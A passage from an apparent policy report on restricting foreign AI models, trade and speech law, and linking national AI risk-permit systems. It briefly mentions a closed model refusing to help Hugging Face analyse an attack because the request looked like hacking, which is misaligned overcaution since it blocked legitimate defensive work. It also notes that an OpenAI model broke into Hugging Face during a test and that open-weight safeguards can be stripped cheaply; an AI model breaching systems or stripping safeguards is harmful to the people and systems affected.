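Free permits would help exporters without these drawbacks. If the government gave the developer 40 of the 50 permits it needs, the developer would pay $100 million instead of $500 million. It would still save $10 million for every unit of risk it cut, provided the number of free permits didn't depend on its current risk or its foreign sales.

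## Could restrictions on foreign models be enforced, and would they be lawful?

A government could enforce permit rules against paid AI services, cloud companies and large employers, but it couldn't stop a determined person from running a downloaded model. The rules would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if they covered both domestic and foreign models than if they singled out models from one country.

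A border charge depends on enforcement, because a developer has little reason to pay if the government can't shut it out of the market. Shutting it out would barely reduce its model's risk, as in the earlier example, but the threat of losing customers could persuade it to pay and admit assessors. That threat is weaker against a developer that gives its model away, because it has much less to lose.

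### Where a government could act

| Target | What the government could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's paid service | Customers of the official website or programming interface | Copies that other companies run |
| App stores | Most new phone users | Websites and apps already on phones |
| Payment firms | Subscriptions and business accounts | Free services and foreign resellers |
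| Cloud hosts | Models that the host sells access to | Models that customers load onto rented machines |
| Business users | Large firms with auditors and contracts to protect | Small firms and secret use |
| Public procurement | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |

Blocking a website is easy to get around. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), although limits on apps and payments would still work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so a government needs only those two companies to cooperate to limit apps. Few businesses would rely on a service they can't legally pay for.

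### What published weights change

Open-weight models are much harder to keep out. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The government could order the main download sites to remove it, but other copies would still circulate on file-sharing networks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model after its release.

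Ordinary software is easier to ban than a downloaded model because it needs its maker's support, while the model keeps working just as well without it. In 2024 the United States barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans or updating the copies they had, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so most people who want to use it have to rent computers or pay a company to host it. The government could enforce restrictions on many of these users through the companies that serve them. But smaller models run on hardware that a small company can afford, and they keep improving.

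A host that sells access to a model knows which model it is running, but one that only rents out machines may not, because its customers load their own software. The government could give hosts a list of digital fingerprints for restricted files, but changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. Companies also routinely adapt models or train new ones on the answers of existing models, and after a few rounds it may be unclear whether the result is still the foreign model.

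Even so, rules for hosts could do a good deal. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policy is often best aimed at the companies that provide access to models. A government could require them to surrender permits for the models they sell, check who their customers are, and watch for misuse that the downloaded model's own safeguards would miss. The government would have to keep these duties manageable. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warning that scaring off the biggest cloud companies would "just drive startups to sketchier providers".

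A government could require large users to disclose which models they run. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee would make defence suppliers keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the software, data and hardware in their AI systems, and hand it over within 48 hours of a request. A company could lie, but an auditor or a former employee might expose it. Disclosure rules should work reasonably well for banks and airlines, but someone planning an attack would ignore them.

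### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States has spent two years arguing about whether to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered four measures, according to Axios:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would mean that American firms needed a licence to export to them.
- Two security offices could publish an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models.
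- An executive order could allow companies to host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over technology supply chains to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. The proposals would have had very different effects. The liability order might have worked much like a ban, because no host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure. The Entity List might have done less than its supporters hoped. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025, and American companies still use GLM. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so it doesn't by itself stop them from downloading what the company publishes.

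Some states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek from government devices, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would have barred federal agencies from using any AI controlled by a foreign adversary, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, as SecurityWeek reported. A draft House bill in April 2026 targeted distillation. It would have required the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copied American models and to consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

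Kimi K3 revived the campaign for restrictions. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, priced far below comparable American models, and published the weights eleven days later. Officials accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to make much difference. Officials again raised the idea of sanctions and liability for hosts. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

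In August the White House completed a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A lobbyist quoted in the article said officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately.

The government then took narrower steps. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory was meant to help organisations resist copying, and was not the warning against using Chinese models that officials had considered in 2025. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government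 had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October.

The strongest measure so far applies only to the government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, but exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

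On 20 November two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and creating an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In early December American companies could still legally use Chinese models for most purposes.

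### Ban them or test them?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee thinks AI models will be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

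The best evidence that foreign models are dangerous concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

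These facts support concern about the model more than a ban on using it. The committee cites attacks on South Korean banks by someone who used a DeepSeek model with a Chinese hacking tool. A rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker. A ban would help more with hidden flaws, since a company that doesn't run a Chinese model can't be harmed by using bad code the model writes. It would also reduce dependence on suppliers that might later raise prices or withdraw access.

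Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the government test every sufficiently capable model, foreign or domestic, for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Models that passed could enter the American market, and the government could withdraw them if later tests found a problem. Testing Chinese open-weight models is feasible, since American government scientists have already done a preliminary analysis of one, Kimi K3.

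A ban would also make some security work harder. After an OpenAI model broke into the website Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers.

Users can remove the safeguards that helped an open-weight model pass a test, so assessors would have to test it with the safeguards off, and it might then fail. Withdrawing a model would end official sales and hosting, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it. A permit system would have both problems too, but it would let the government charge for a moderate risk, which a pass-or-fail test could only allow or forbid. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position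 to Just Security, opposing both bans and any exemption for open models from duties to reduce risk.

### Rules in China, Italy and the EU

China already requires approval before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer must submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's controls on content. A technical standard issued in 2024 required developers to sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It also required companies building on someone else's model to choose one that had completed the approval process. By March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

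The system is easier to enforce in China than it would be elsewhere, because the state already blocks many foreign websites and closely controls domestic platforms. The rules exempt companies that use AI only internally. They are a precedent for making market access conditional, but they focus heavily on political content, so they are a poor guide to measuring catastrophic risk.

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it. The order did not affect the published weights, which an Italian company could still run on its own machines.

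South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. The app returned in April. But correcting a privacy policy costs very little, and the company might have reacted differently if it had faced a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars in permits.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers too. It gives open-source developers fewer duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

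The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under these powers, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. A fine would be easiest to collect from a Chinese developer that had subsidiaries or sold cloud services in Europe, and a withdrawal order would be easier to enforce against European companies hosting the model than against a developer in China.

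### Discrimination under world trade rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has separate agreements for goods and services. Both require a country to treat all members alike. The goods agreement also requires it to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. The services agreement requires it to treat foreign suppliers the same as domestic ones only in sectors it has agreed to open. The United States and the EU have both opened computer services, which probably include access to AI models.

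Using a model over the internet is most naturally classed as a service, while a model inside a robot is part of a good. Downloaded files are harder to classify, and governments have argued since the 1990s about software sent electronically. Downloads also pose a problem under American law. Just Security suggests that companies take complaints about copying to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court limited the Commission's power to physical articles, so it probably can't keep out a downloaded model.

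Both WTO agreements allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, unless a country uses them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, argue that restrictions on trade in unsafe AI would qualify. They say WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

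Preventing catastrophes is an important goal, and Trager and colleagues expect restrictions to pass the rest of the test if they work and follow internationally agreed standards. But a country that adopted a cap alone would have no such standards to cite. A ban on Chinese models would do badly on two of the four points, because it would help little to prevent catastrophes while downloaded copies remained in use, and China could point to safety testing as a less restrictive alternative.

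Antigua's case against the United States is a useful precedent because it also involved an online service. The United States had banned internet gambling from abroad. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but ruled against the United States because American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A capping country could lose for the same reason if it required permits for Chinese open-weight models but exempted American ones.

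The security exception is broader and lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. But the main clause applies only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges could check whether such an emergency existed, and in 2022 panels rejected American claims that tariffs on steel and aluminium met this test. The United States would have a better argument about Chinese models that can carry out cyberattacks, but it could hardly use the same argument against a French developer.

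### What the fight over CBAM means for permits

The EU's carbon border charge is the nearest legal test for a charge on AI models. Russia opened a WTO dispute over it in May 2025, alleging that it discriminates against foreign goods, and India and China have also objected. No ruling seems to have followed. The EU argues that importers pay the same carbon price as European producers, with a deduction for the free allowances those producers still get.

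A country with a risk permit cap would likewise need to treat foreign and domestic developers alike. In the earlier example, free permits cut a domestic developer's bill from $500 million to $100 million. If a foreign developer with the same risk still paid the full amount, it would have an easy discrimination case. The government would have to offer foreign developers the same share of free permits, and apply the same high default to any developer, foreign or domestic, that refused to admit assessors.

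Credit for foreign permits is harder to defend, because developers of two equally risky models would pay different amounts depending on where the models came from. An earlier dispute suggests that this could be lawful if the government is flexible. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that didn't protect sea turtles as American law required. The Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998, then in 2001 accepted a revised version that allowed other methods if they were comparably effective. Harm to turtles, like risk from a laboratory, comes from how the product is made and leaves no trace in the product itself.

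Losing a case might not matter much in practice. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can often prevent a final ruling by appealing. Even a final ruling can have little effect. Antigua won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the United States, which kept its restrictions. A large trading partner wouldn't need the WTO's permission to retaliate.

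### Duties on downloads

Starting in 1998, WTO members repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium lapsed in 2026 after members failed to renew it at a March conference in Cameroon. The WTO's General Council has since met without deciding what to do about it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Sixty-seven members have their own agreement on electronic commerce that bans such duties, but its legal status is in dispute. The United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning it in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Many countries have also promised in bilateral and regional trade deals not to charge these duties.

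The moratorium's lapse removes one objection to a tariff on foreign models, but the moratorium probably never prevented a permit requirement. It covered customs duties, which apply only to imports, and not domestic taxes or regulations that apply to every supplier. A government would therefore be wise to charge both foreign and domestic companies when they sell or host a model, instead of taxing the file as it crosses the border.

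### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing or downloading weights would face a First Amendment challenge. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Americans also have some right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

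Weights may get less protection than source code, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read. Courts also allow some regulation of what code does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it agreed the program was speech. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a model that could help build a biological weapon than for restricting every model from China.

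The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 would support only some restrictions on foreign models. The court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because the app collected so much data on Americans. That reasoning would support restrictions on DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, but not on an American company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers.

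Emergency powers are also a weak basis for a ban. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts "informational materials", both imports and exports, and a federal judge relied on that exemption in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new statute, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Which measures would probably survive

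Restrictions on government procurement are the safest legally. WTO rules on equal treatment largely exempt what governments buy for their own use, and China hasn't joined the separate agreement that opens public contracts to foreign suppliers. Nobody has a free-speech right to sell software to the government. But procurement rules alone would do little about leakage, because most AI customers are private.

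A permit requirement for any company that sells or hosts a model above a set level of risk, whatever country the model comes from, is the measure covering private customers that is most likely to survive a legal challenge. It regulates a commercial service and does not restrict publication, so the free-speech objection is weaker. It also applies to domestic developers, so foreign governments would find discrimination harder to prove. The United States would need a new law to impose it, and developers would probably challenge the risk estimates in court, since each unit of estimated risk could cost them millions of dollars.

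A ban on hosting Chinese models would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but the government would have to explain why a model's origin makes it dangerous even when it runs entirely on American computers. Evidence of a hidden flaw in a particular model would greatly strengthen the government's case. A general ban on downloading or publishing weights would be the hardest to defend and to enforce.

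## How could national permit systems be linked?

Two countries link their permit systems when each accepts the other's permits, as Britain and the EU agreed to do for carbon in November 2026. Linking risk permit systems could make both caps cheaper to meet and end border charges between the two countries. It could also raise total risk if the countries measure risk differently. The United States and China, which have most of the world's frontier computing capacity, have started talking about AI incidents but have announced no joint work on measuring risk.

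### When the other country has a cap too

Activity that moves abroad raises the world's total only if the receiving country lets its own total rise. *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (Pirlot, 2024) distinguishes climate agreements that put a binding ceiling on emissions from those that don't. Under a ceiling, emissions can move between countries but the total stays below it, so protecting the climate doesn't require measures against leakage. Pirlot finds that neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement fully contains leakage in this way.

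Suppose country A caps risk at 600 units and country B at 400, and a developer responsible for 50 units moves from A to B. The developer must buy 50 risk permits from developers already in B, who must then cut their own risk by 50 units. Other developers in A can use the 50 permits it no longer needs, so the world total stays at 1,000. If A cancels those permits instead, the total falls to 950.

B's cap has to be tight for this to work. If B issues 500 permits when its developers impose only 400 units of risk, it can take in another 100 units before anyone has to reduce risk. This happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which gave Russia and Ukraine limits far above what they emitted after their heavy industry collapsed in the 1990s.

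Two countries with tight caps therefore don't need to link their permit systems to stop leakage between them. A link would mainly lower costs, for the same reason that trading within one country does. It can also save developers from paying twice for the same risk. Leakage to countries outside both caps would remain, though the carbon models suggest that it shrinks as the caps cover more of the world.

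### Degrees of linkage

| Arrangement | What A accepts from B | What A has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Credit at the border | Permits that B's developers have already surrendered there | B's limit on permits |
| Mutual recognition of assessments | B's estimates of its developers' risk | B's assessors |
| One-way acceptance | B's permits, when A's developers hand them in | B's limit and its assessors |
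| Full two-way trade | The same, and B accepts A's permits too | B's limit and its assessors |

A border credit requires the least trust, because A still assesses each foreign model itself. If B has scored a model at 50 units and A thinks the true figure is 100, A can charge the developer for the missing 50.

Under mutual recognition, countries accept the same assessments without trading permits. A developer goes through one inspection, and each country uses the result to work out what the developer owes. Similarly, American and European regulators began accepting each other's inspections of drug factories in 2017, but the Americans evaluated each EU member state's inspectorate separately and did not finish until 2019. AI assessors would have to earn comparable confidence with much less of a track record.

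Under one-way acceptance, A's permit price can't rise much above B's, because A's developers can buy B's permits instead. Norway let its companies use EU carbon allowances from 2005 to 2007, while EU companies couldn't use Norwegian ones. Australia planned to do the same from 2015, as a step towards full trade with the EU in 2018, but a new government abolished the Australian carbon price in 2014. Two-way trade is the fullest form of linking and gives both countries a single price.

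### How carbon markets linked

Switzerland and the EU began negotiating in 2011, signed an agreement in 2017 and linked their carbon markets in 2020. The Swiss market covered only about 5 million tonnes of emissions a year, so it could hardly have disturbed the EU's. Most of the difficulty was political. According to Energy Advice Hub's *The UK EU ETS agreement*, a Swiss referendum on freedom of movement held up the talks considerably.

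California and Quebec linked faster, in January 2014, because they had written their rules from a common template. California's legislature had already required the governor to find, before any link, that the other government's programme was at least as strict and that California could still enforce its own law. The US federal government sued in 2019, arguing that a state had no power to make such an agreement with a foreign government, and lost in 2020.

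Ontario joined California and Quebec's linked permit market in January 2018 and left within six months. Doug Ford, who was elected premier after promising to scrap Ontario's system, announced its end on 15 June. California and Quebec blocked transfers from Ontario's accounts the same day, to stop companies there from selling permits that were about to become worthless in Ontario. Under the linking agreement, a departing member only had to try to give a year's notice.

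By then, a net total of about 13 million permits had moved from Ontario into the other two markets. Ontario no longer had a cap to match them, so companies in California and Quebec could have emitted an extra 13 million tonnes. The two governments later withdrew the same number of their own permits to compensate.

The newest link is between the British and EU carbon markets. Britain belonged to the EU's market until the end of 2020 and then launched its own, which largely copied the EU's design, according to the German Environment Agency's *Commonalities and Differences Between the EU ETS 1 and the UK ETS* (2026). The two sides committed to a link in May 2025 and concluded the talks on 20 November 2026. They aim to start on 1 January 2028, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026). Even in this unusually easy case, the two markets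 will have been separate for seven years.

Britain made most of the concessions. It will keep its rules in line with the EU's as they change, and in return it gets a say in drafting those rules. ICAP, a partnership of governments that run carbon markets, calls this alignment a key pillar of the agreement. IISD's *Why Linking EU and UK Emissions Trading Systems Is a Win–Win* says Britain's cap must be at least as ambitious as the EU's. Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) reports that Britain will also abolish the minimum price at its permit auctions, because a floor in only one part of a linked market would be impractical. Australia had agreed to give up its planned price floor for the same reason.

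Permit systems can be linked even if they differ in coverage and price. The EU's carbon market covers about 40% of its emissions and Britain's about 25%, according to *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026), a Reuters explainer. Before the link, an EU permit cost around $90 a tonne and a British one $79.

Britain sought a link with the EU's permit system partly because of the EU's carbon border charge. Each side will exempt the other from its border charge once the link is running, if the EU passes the necessary legislation. The British government says this will exempt £6.5 billion of exports from the EU's charge. UK in a Changing Europe (2025), a research network, had warned that the EU might refuse a temporary exemption before the link was running, for fear that other countries would ask for one. But 40 industry bodies had already called for a link in April 2021, before the EU published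 its proposal for a border charge, because they wanted a larger and steadier market.

### How a link can raise risk

Governments that linked their carbon permit systems could assume that a tonne of carbon dioxide in one country equals a tonne in another, but assessors of AI risk have no such common measure.

Suppose country A's assessors score developers' risk correctly, while country B's score every developer at half its true risk. A issues 600 permits, and its developers impose 600 units of true risk. B issues 200 permits, but its developers impose 400 units. If a developer in B buys one permit from A, A's developers cut one unit and B's add two, so total risk rises by one unit. If a developer in B sells one permit to A, B's developers must cut two units to free it and A's add only one, so total risk falls by one unit.

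| True risk | No link | B buys 100 permits | B sells 100 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 500 | 700 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| World | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |

One of the two errors is more likely than the other, because the scoring affects who wants to buy. If cutting a true unit costs $10 million in both countries, freeing a permit costs $10 million in A but $20 million in B, where two true units must be cut. Developers in B will therefore buy from A, and total risk will rise. B becomes a seller only if it can cut a true unit for less than half the cost in A.

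Scores that are too high also raise total risk. If B's assessors double every score, a developer in B that cuts one true unit for $10 million frees two permits, at $5 million each. It will sell both to A, where risk rises by two units. So when true costs are similar, scoring differences in either direction lead to trades that raise the total.

When two countries link their permit systems, agreement between their risk assessors matters more than accuracy. If both countries scored risk at half its true value, the total risk would be twice what they thought, but trading permits between them would not increase it further.

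Carbon markets had a version of this problem with credits for individual projects. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects in Russia and Ukraine could earn credits for reducing emissions and sell them abroad, mostly to companies in the EU. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that many of the projects would have gone ahead anyway. They estimated that the credits might have made world emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home.

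If A knew the size of B's error, it could correct for it by requiring two of its own permits for each unit B had scored. In practice A would only suspect an error, and B's government would resent the accusation. A limit on how many permits B's developers can buy from A is easier to negotiate. If the limit were 20 a year, the error in the example could add at most 20 units.

### Issuing permits in order to sell them

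A link can also change the caps. The economist Carsten Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, modelled governments that set their own caps knowing that their companies can trade permits. In the model, each government weighs the money from an extra permit against the harm to its own country and ignores the harm to other countries.

Suppose A's government puts the harm from one more unit of risk at $8 million and B's puts it at $2 million. Without trade, each issues permits until the price at home equals its own figure. With trade, each government instead chooses a number of permits such that:

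Price + (permits sold × change in price caused by one more permit) = harm per unit to that country

Extra permits lower the price of all permits, which hurts the seller and helps the buyer by the same amount. Adding the two governments' equations cancels this effect and leaves twice the price equal to $8 million plus $2 million, so the common price is $5 million.

If developers in each country cut risk by 50 units for every $1 million increase in the permit price, A's risk rises by 150 units as its price falls from $8 million to $5 million, and B's risk falls by 150, so the total doesn't change. But B's government has issued 150 more permits than before and A's has issued 150 fewer, so A pays B both for cuts and for permits that B created to sell.

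The total does change if developers in the two countries respond differently. If A's developers cut 100 units for every $1 million and B's still cut 50, A's risk rises by 300 and the total by 150. If B's developers are more responsive instead, the total falls by 150. Helm shows more generally that trade can raise or lower emissions, because countries that worry less about the harm tend to loosen their caps while more worried ones tighten theirs.

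Governments could fix their caps before trade begins to prevent each other from issuing extra permits, as Britain and the EU have tried to do for carbon. This is harder for AI because governments might have good reason to revise a risk cap every year as models change, whereas a carbon cap can follow a published path for decades. Each revision would be a chance to issue more permits.

### What the countries would have to agree first

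Linked permit systems would first need a shared definition of catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is far worse than the same chance of killing 50, and a market that treated permits for the two risks as equal would fill up with permits for the worse one.

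Assessors in the two countries would need a common method and a way to check that they were applying it the same way. Both teams could score the same few models without seeing each other's results. If one team's scores were consistently half the other's, the governments would know about the discrepancy before any permits were traded.

Each country would also have to check on the other's developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a way to look for secret training runs without exposing trade secrets. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared run can't answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the check wouldn't show how dangerous the resulting model was.

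Penalties matter more in a linked market than in a separate one. If permits sell for $10 million in country A, and country B fines developers only $2 million for each missing permit, a developer in B can sell its permits to developers in A and pay the fine, making $8 million on each. Risk then rises in A without falling in B. The EU prevents this in its carbon market by making companies hand over the missing allowances the following year as well as pay the fine. Both countries would need a similar rule.

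Ontario's departure shows why a linking agreement should set the terms of exit from the start. If B sold 200 permits to A and then abolished its cap, A's developers could impose 200 extra units of risk with no matching reduction in B. California and Quebec made up for such a loss by withdrawing permits later. That was acceptable for a gas that builds up over decades, but reducing catastrophe risk later can't undo a year of extra risk. A safer agreement would let A suspend B's permits immediately, including those A's developers had already bought. Buyers would pay less for permits that might be suspended, and would have a reason to consider whether B's government was likely to keep its commitments.

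### How bank regulators dealt with leakage

Bank regulators faced the same problem, though without tradable permits. From 1998 to 2007, the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised. This was the amount of shareholders' money the bank needed for a given amount of lending. The regulator did not set requirements for branches of foreign banks, which their home regulators supervised. *Does Macroprudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that banks lent less when their requirements rose, and that foreign branches serving the same sectors then lent more, replacing about a third of the reduction.

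This leakage happened inside one country without any bank moving, because foreign branches were already in London and could lend to the same companies. Customers could similarly switch to a foreign AI model. The leakage, at a third, was also far larger than the carbon leakage most studies of European industry found.

The Basel Committee, in which bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, adopted a reciprocity rule in 2010. When a country raises its countercyclical buffer (the extra capital banks must hold during a credit boom), foreign regulators apply the increase to their own banks' lending in that country. If Britain sets the buffer at 2% and a French bank does a fifth of its lending in Britain, the French regulator makes the bank hold extra capital equal to 0.4% of all its lending. Regulators must reciprocate buffers of up to 2.5%.

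AI permit systems could borrow an idea from bank regulation, where the regulator with the power to inspect a firm can enforce another country's rule. If a developer based in country B sold its model in country A, B's assessors could check that it held enough of A's permits, so A would not need to send inspectors into a foreign laboratory. Regulators can divide a bank's risk between countries because its loans have a location, but they couldn't divide the risk from a model in the same way.

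Even banks, with decades of data on loans that went bad, don't measure risk consistently. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. It found that differences in method alone could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks were closer together. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe would surely vary more.

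### Why a country would join

A country gets much of the benefit of other countries' caps without adopting its own, so it needs some other reason to adopt one. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries with a minimum carbon price put a flat tariff on everything they import from countries without one, regardless of how much carbon the goods contain, to make staying out more expensive than joining.

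Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no large club held together. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large club, because joining cost too much. The same would presumably hold for AI, where a small penalty could attract members to a modest cap but a strict cap would need a severe penalty.

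One advantage of a flat tariff for risk permits is that nobody would need to estimate the risk of foreign models. But it would be much harder to defend under trade law than a charge that treats foreign and domestic models alike. The members would also need to be important customers. The EU's border charge alone cut China's modelled cost of joining a carbon price by only 7%.

Trager and colleagues would use market access more selectively. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. National regulators would oversee developers, so a country with advanced laboratories would not have to open them to foreign inspectors. Countries with little expertise could ask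 the organization to monitor companies for them.

Governments often fail to punish one another because each hopes that others will do it. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans a condition of certification. A country that let in uncertified goods would risk losing access to the other members' markets, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

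The Financial Action Task Force, one of their models, offers some evidence that certifying countries works. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was listed. Banks can avoid a listed country fairly easily, but an importer would find it much harder to avoid every product that someone in the supply chain had designed with an uncertified AI model.

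Certification would also not be enough to link permit systems, because it shows that a country has competent regulators and adequate rules but not that 50 units in one country equal 50 in another. It would still be a sensible first condition for linking, much like the findings that California's governor had to make about Quebec.

Belfield would link national systems through access to chips instead of markets. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This is plausible because many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies, whereas each product that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan starts with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identification number, followed by random audits to find missing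 chips.

This would put strong pressure on a country like Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which could hardly host foreign training runs without imported chips. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and accepts that the case for them would weaken if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

China is the hardest case for a plan that offers chips in exchange for a cap. The United States already withholds its best chips, so it could offer those, but the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese ones. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy while it built up its own industry, which he thought was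 probably many years behind. The offer would become less attractive as Chinese chips caught up.

### The United States and China

If the United States and China both had tight caps, very little frontier development could leak anywhere else for now. The two countries wouldn't need to trade permits, and keeping their caps separate would make mistakes in measurement less harmful, because a permit issued in one country could not add risk in the other. Each government would still want to know whether the other's cap was real.

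Talks between the US and China in 2026 dealt with simpler matters. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that by September officials were proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

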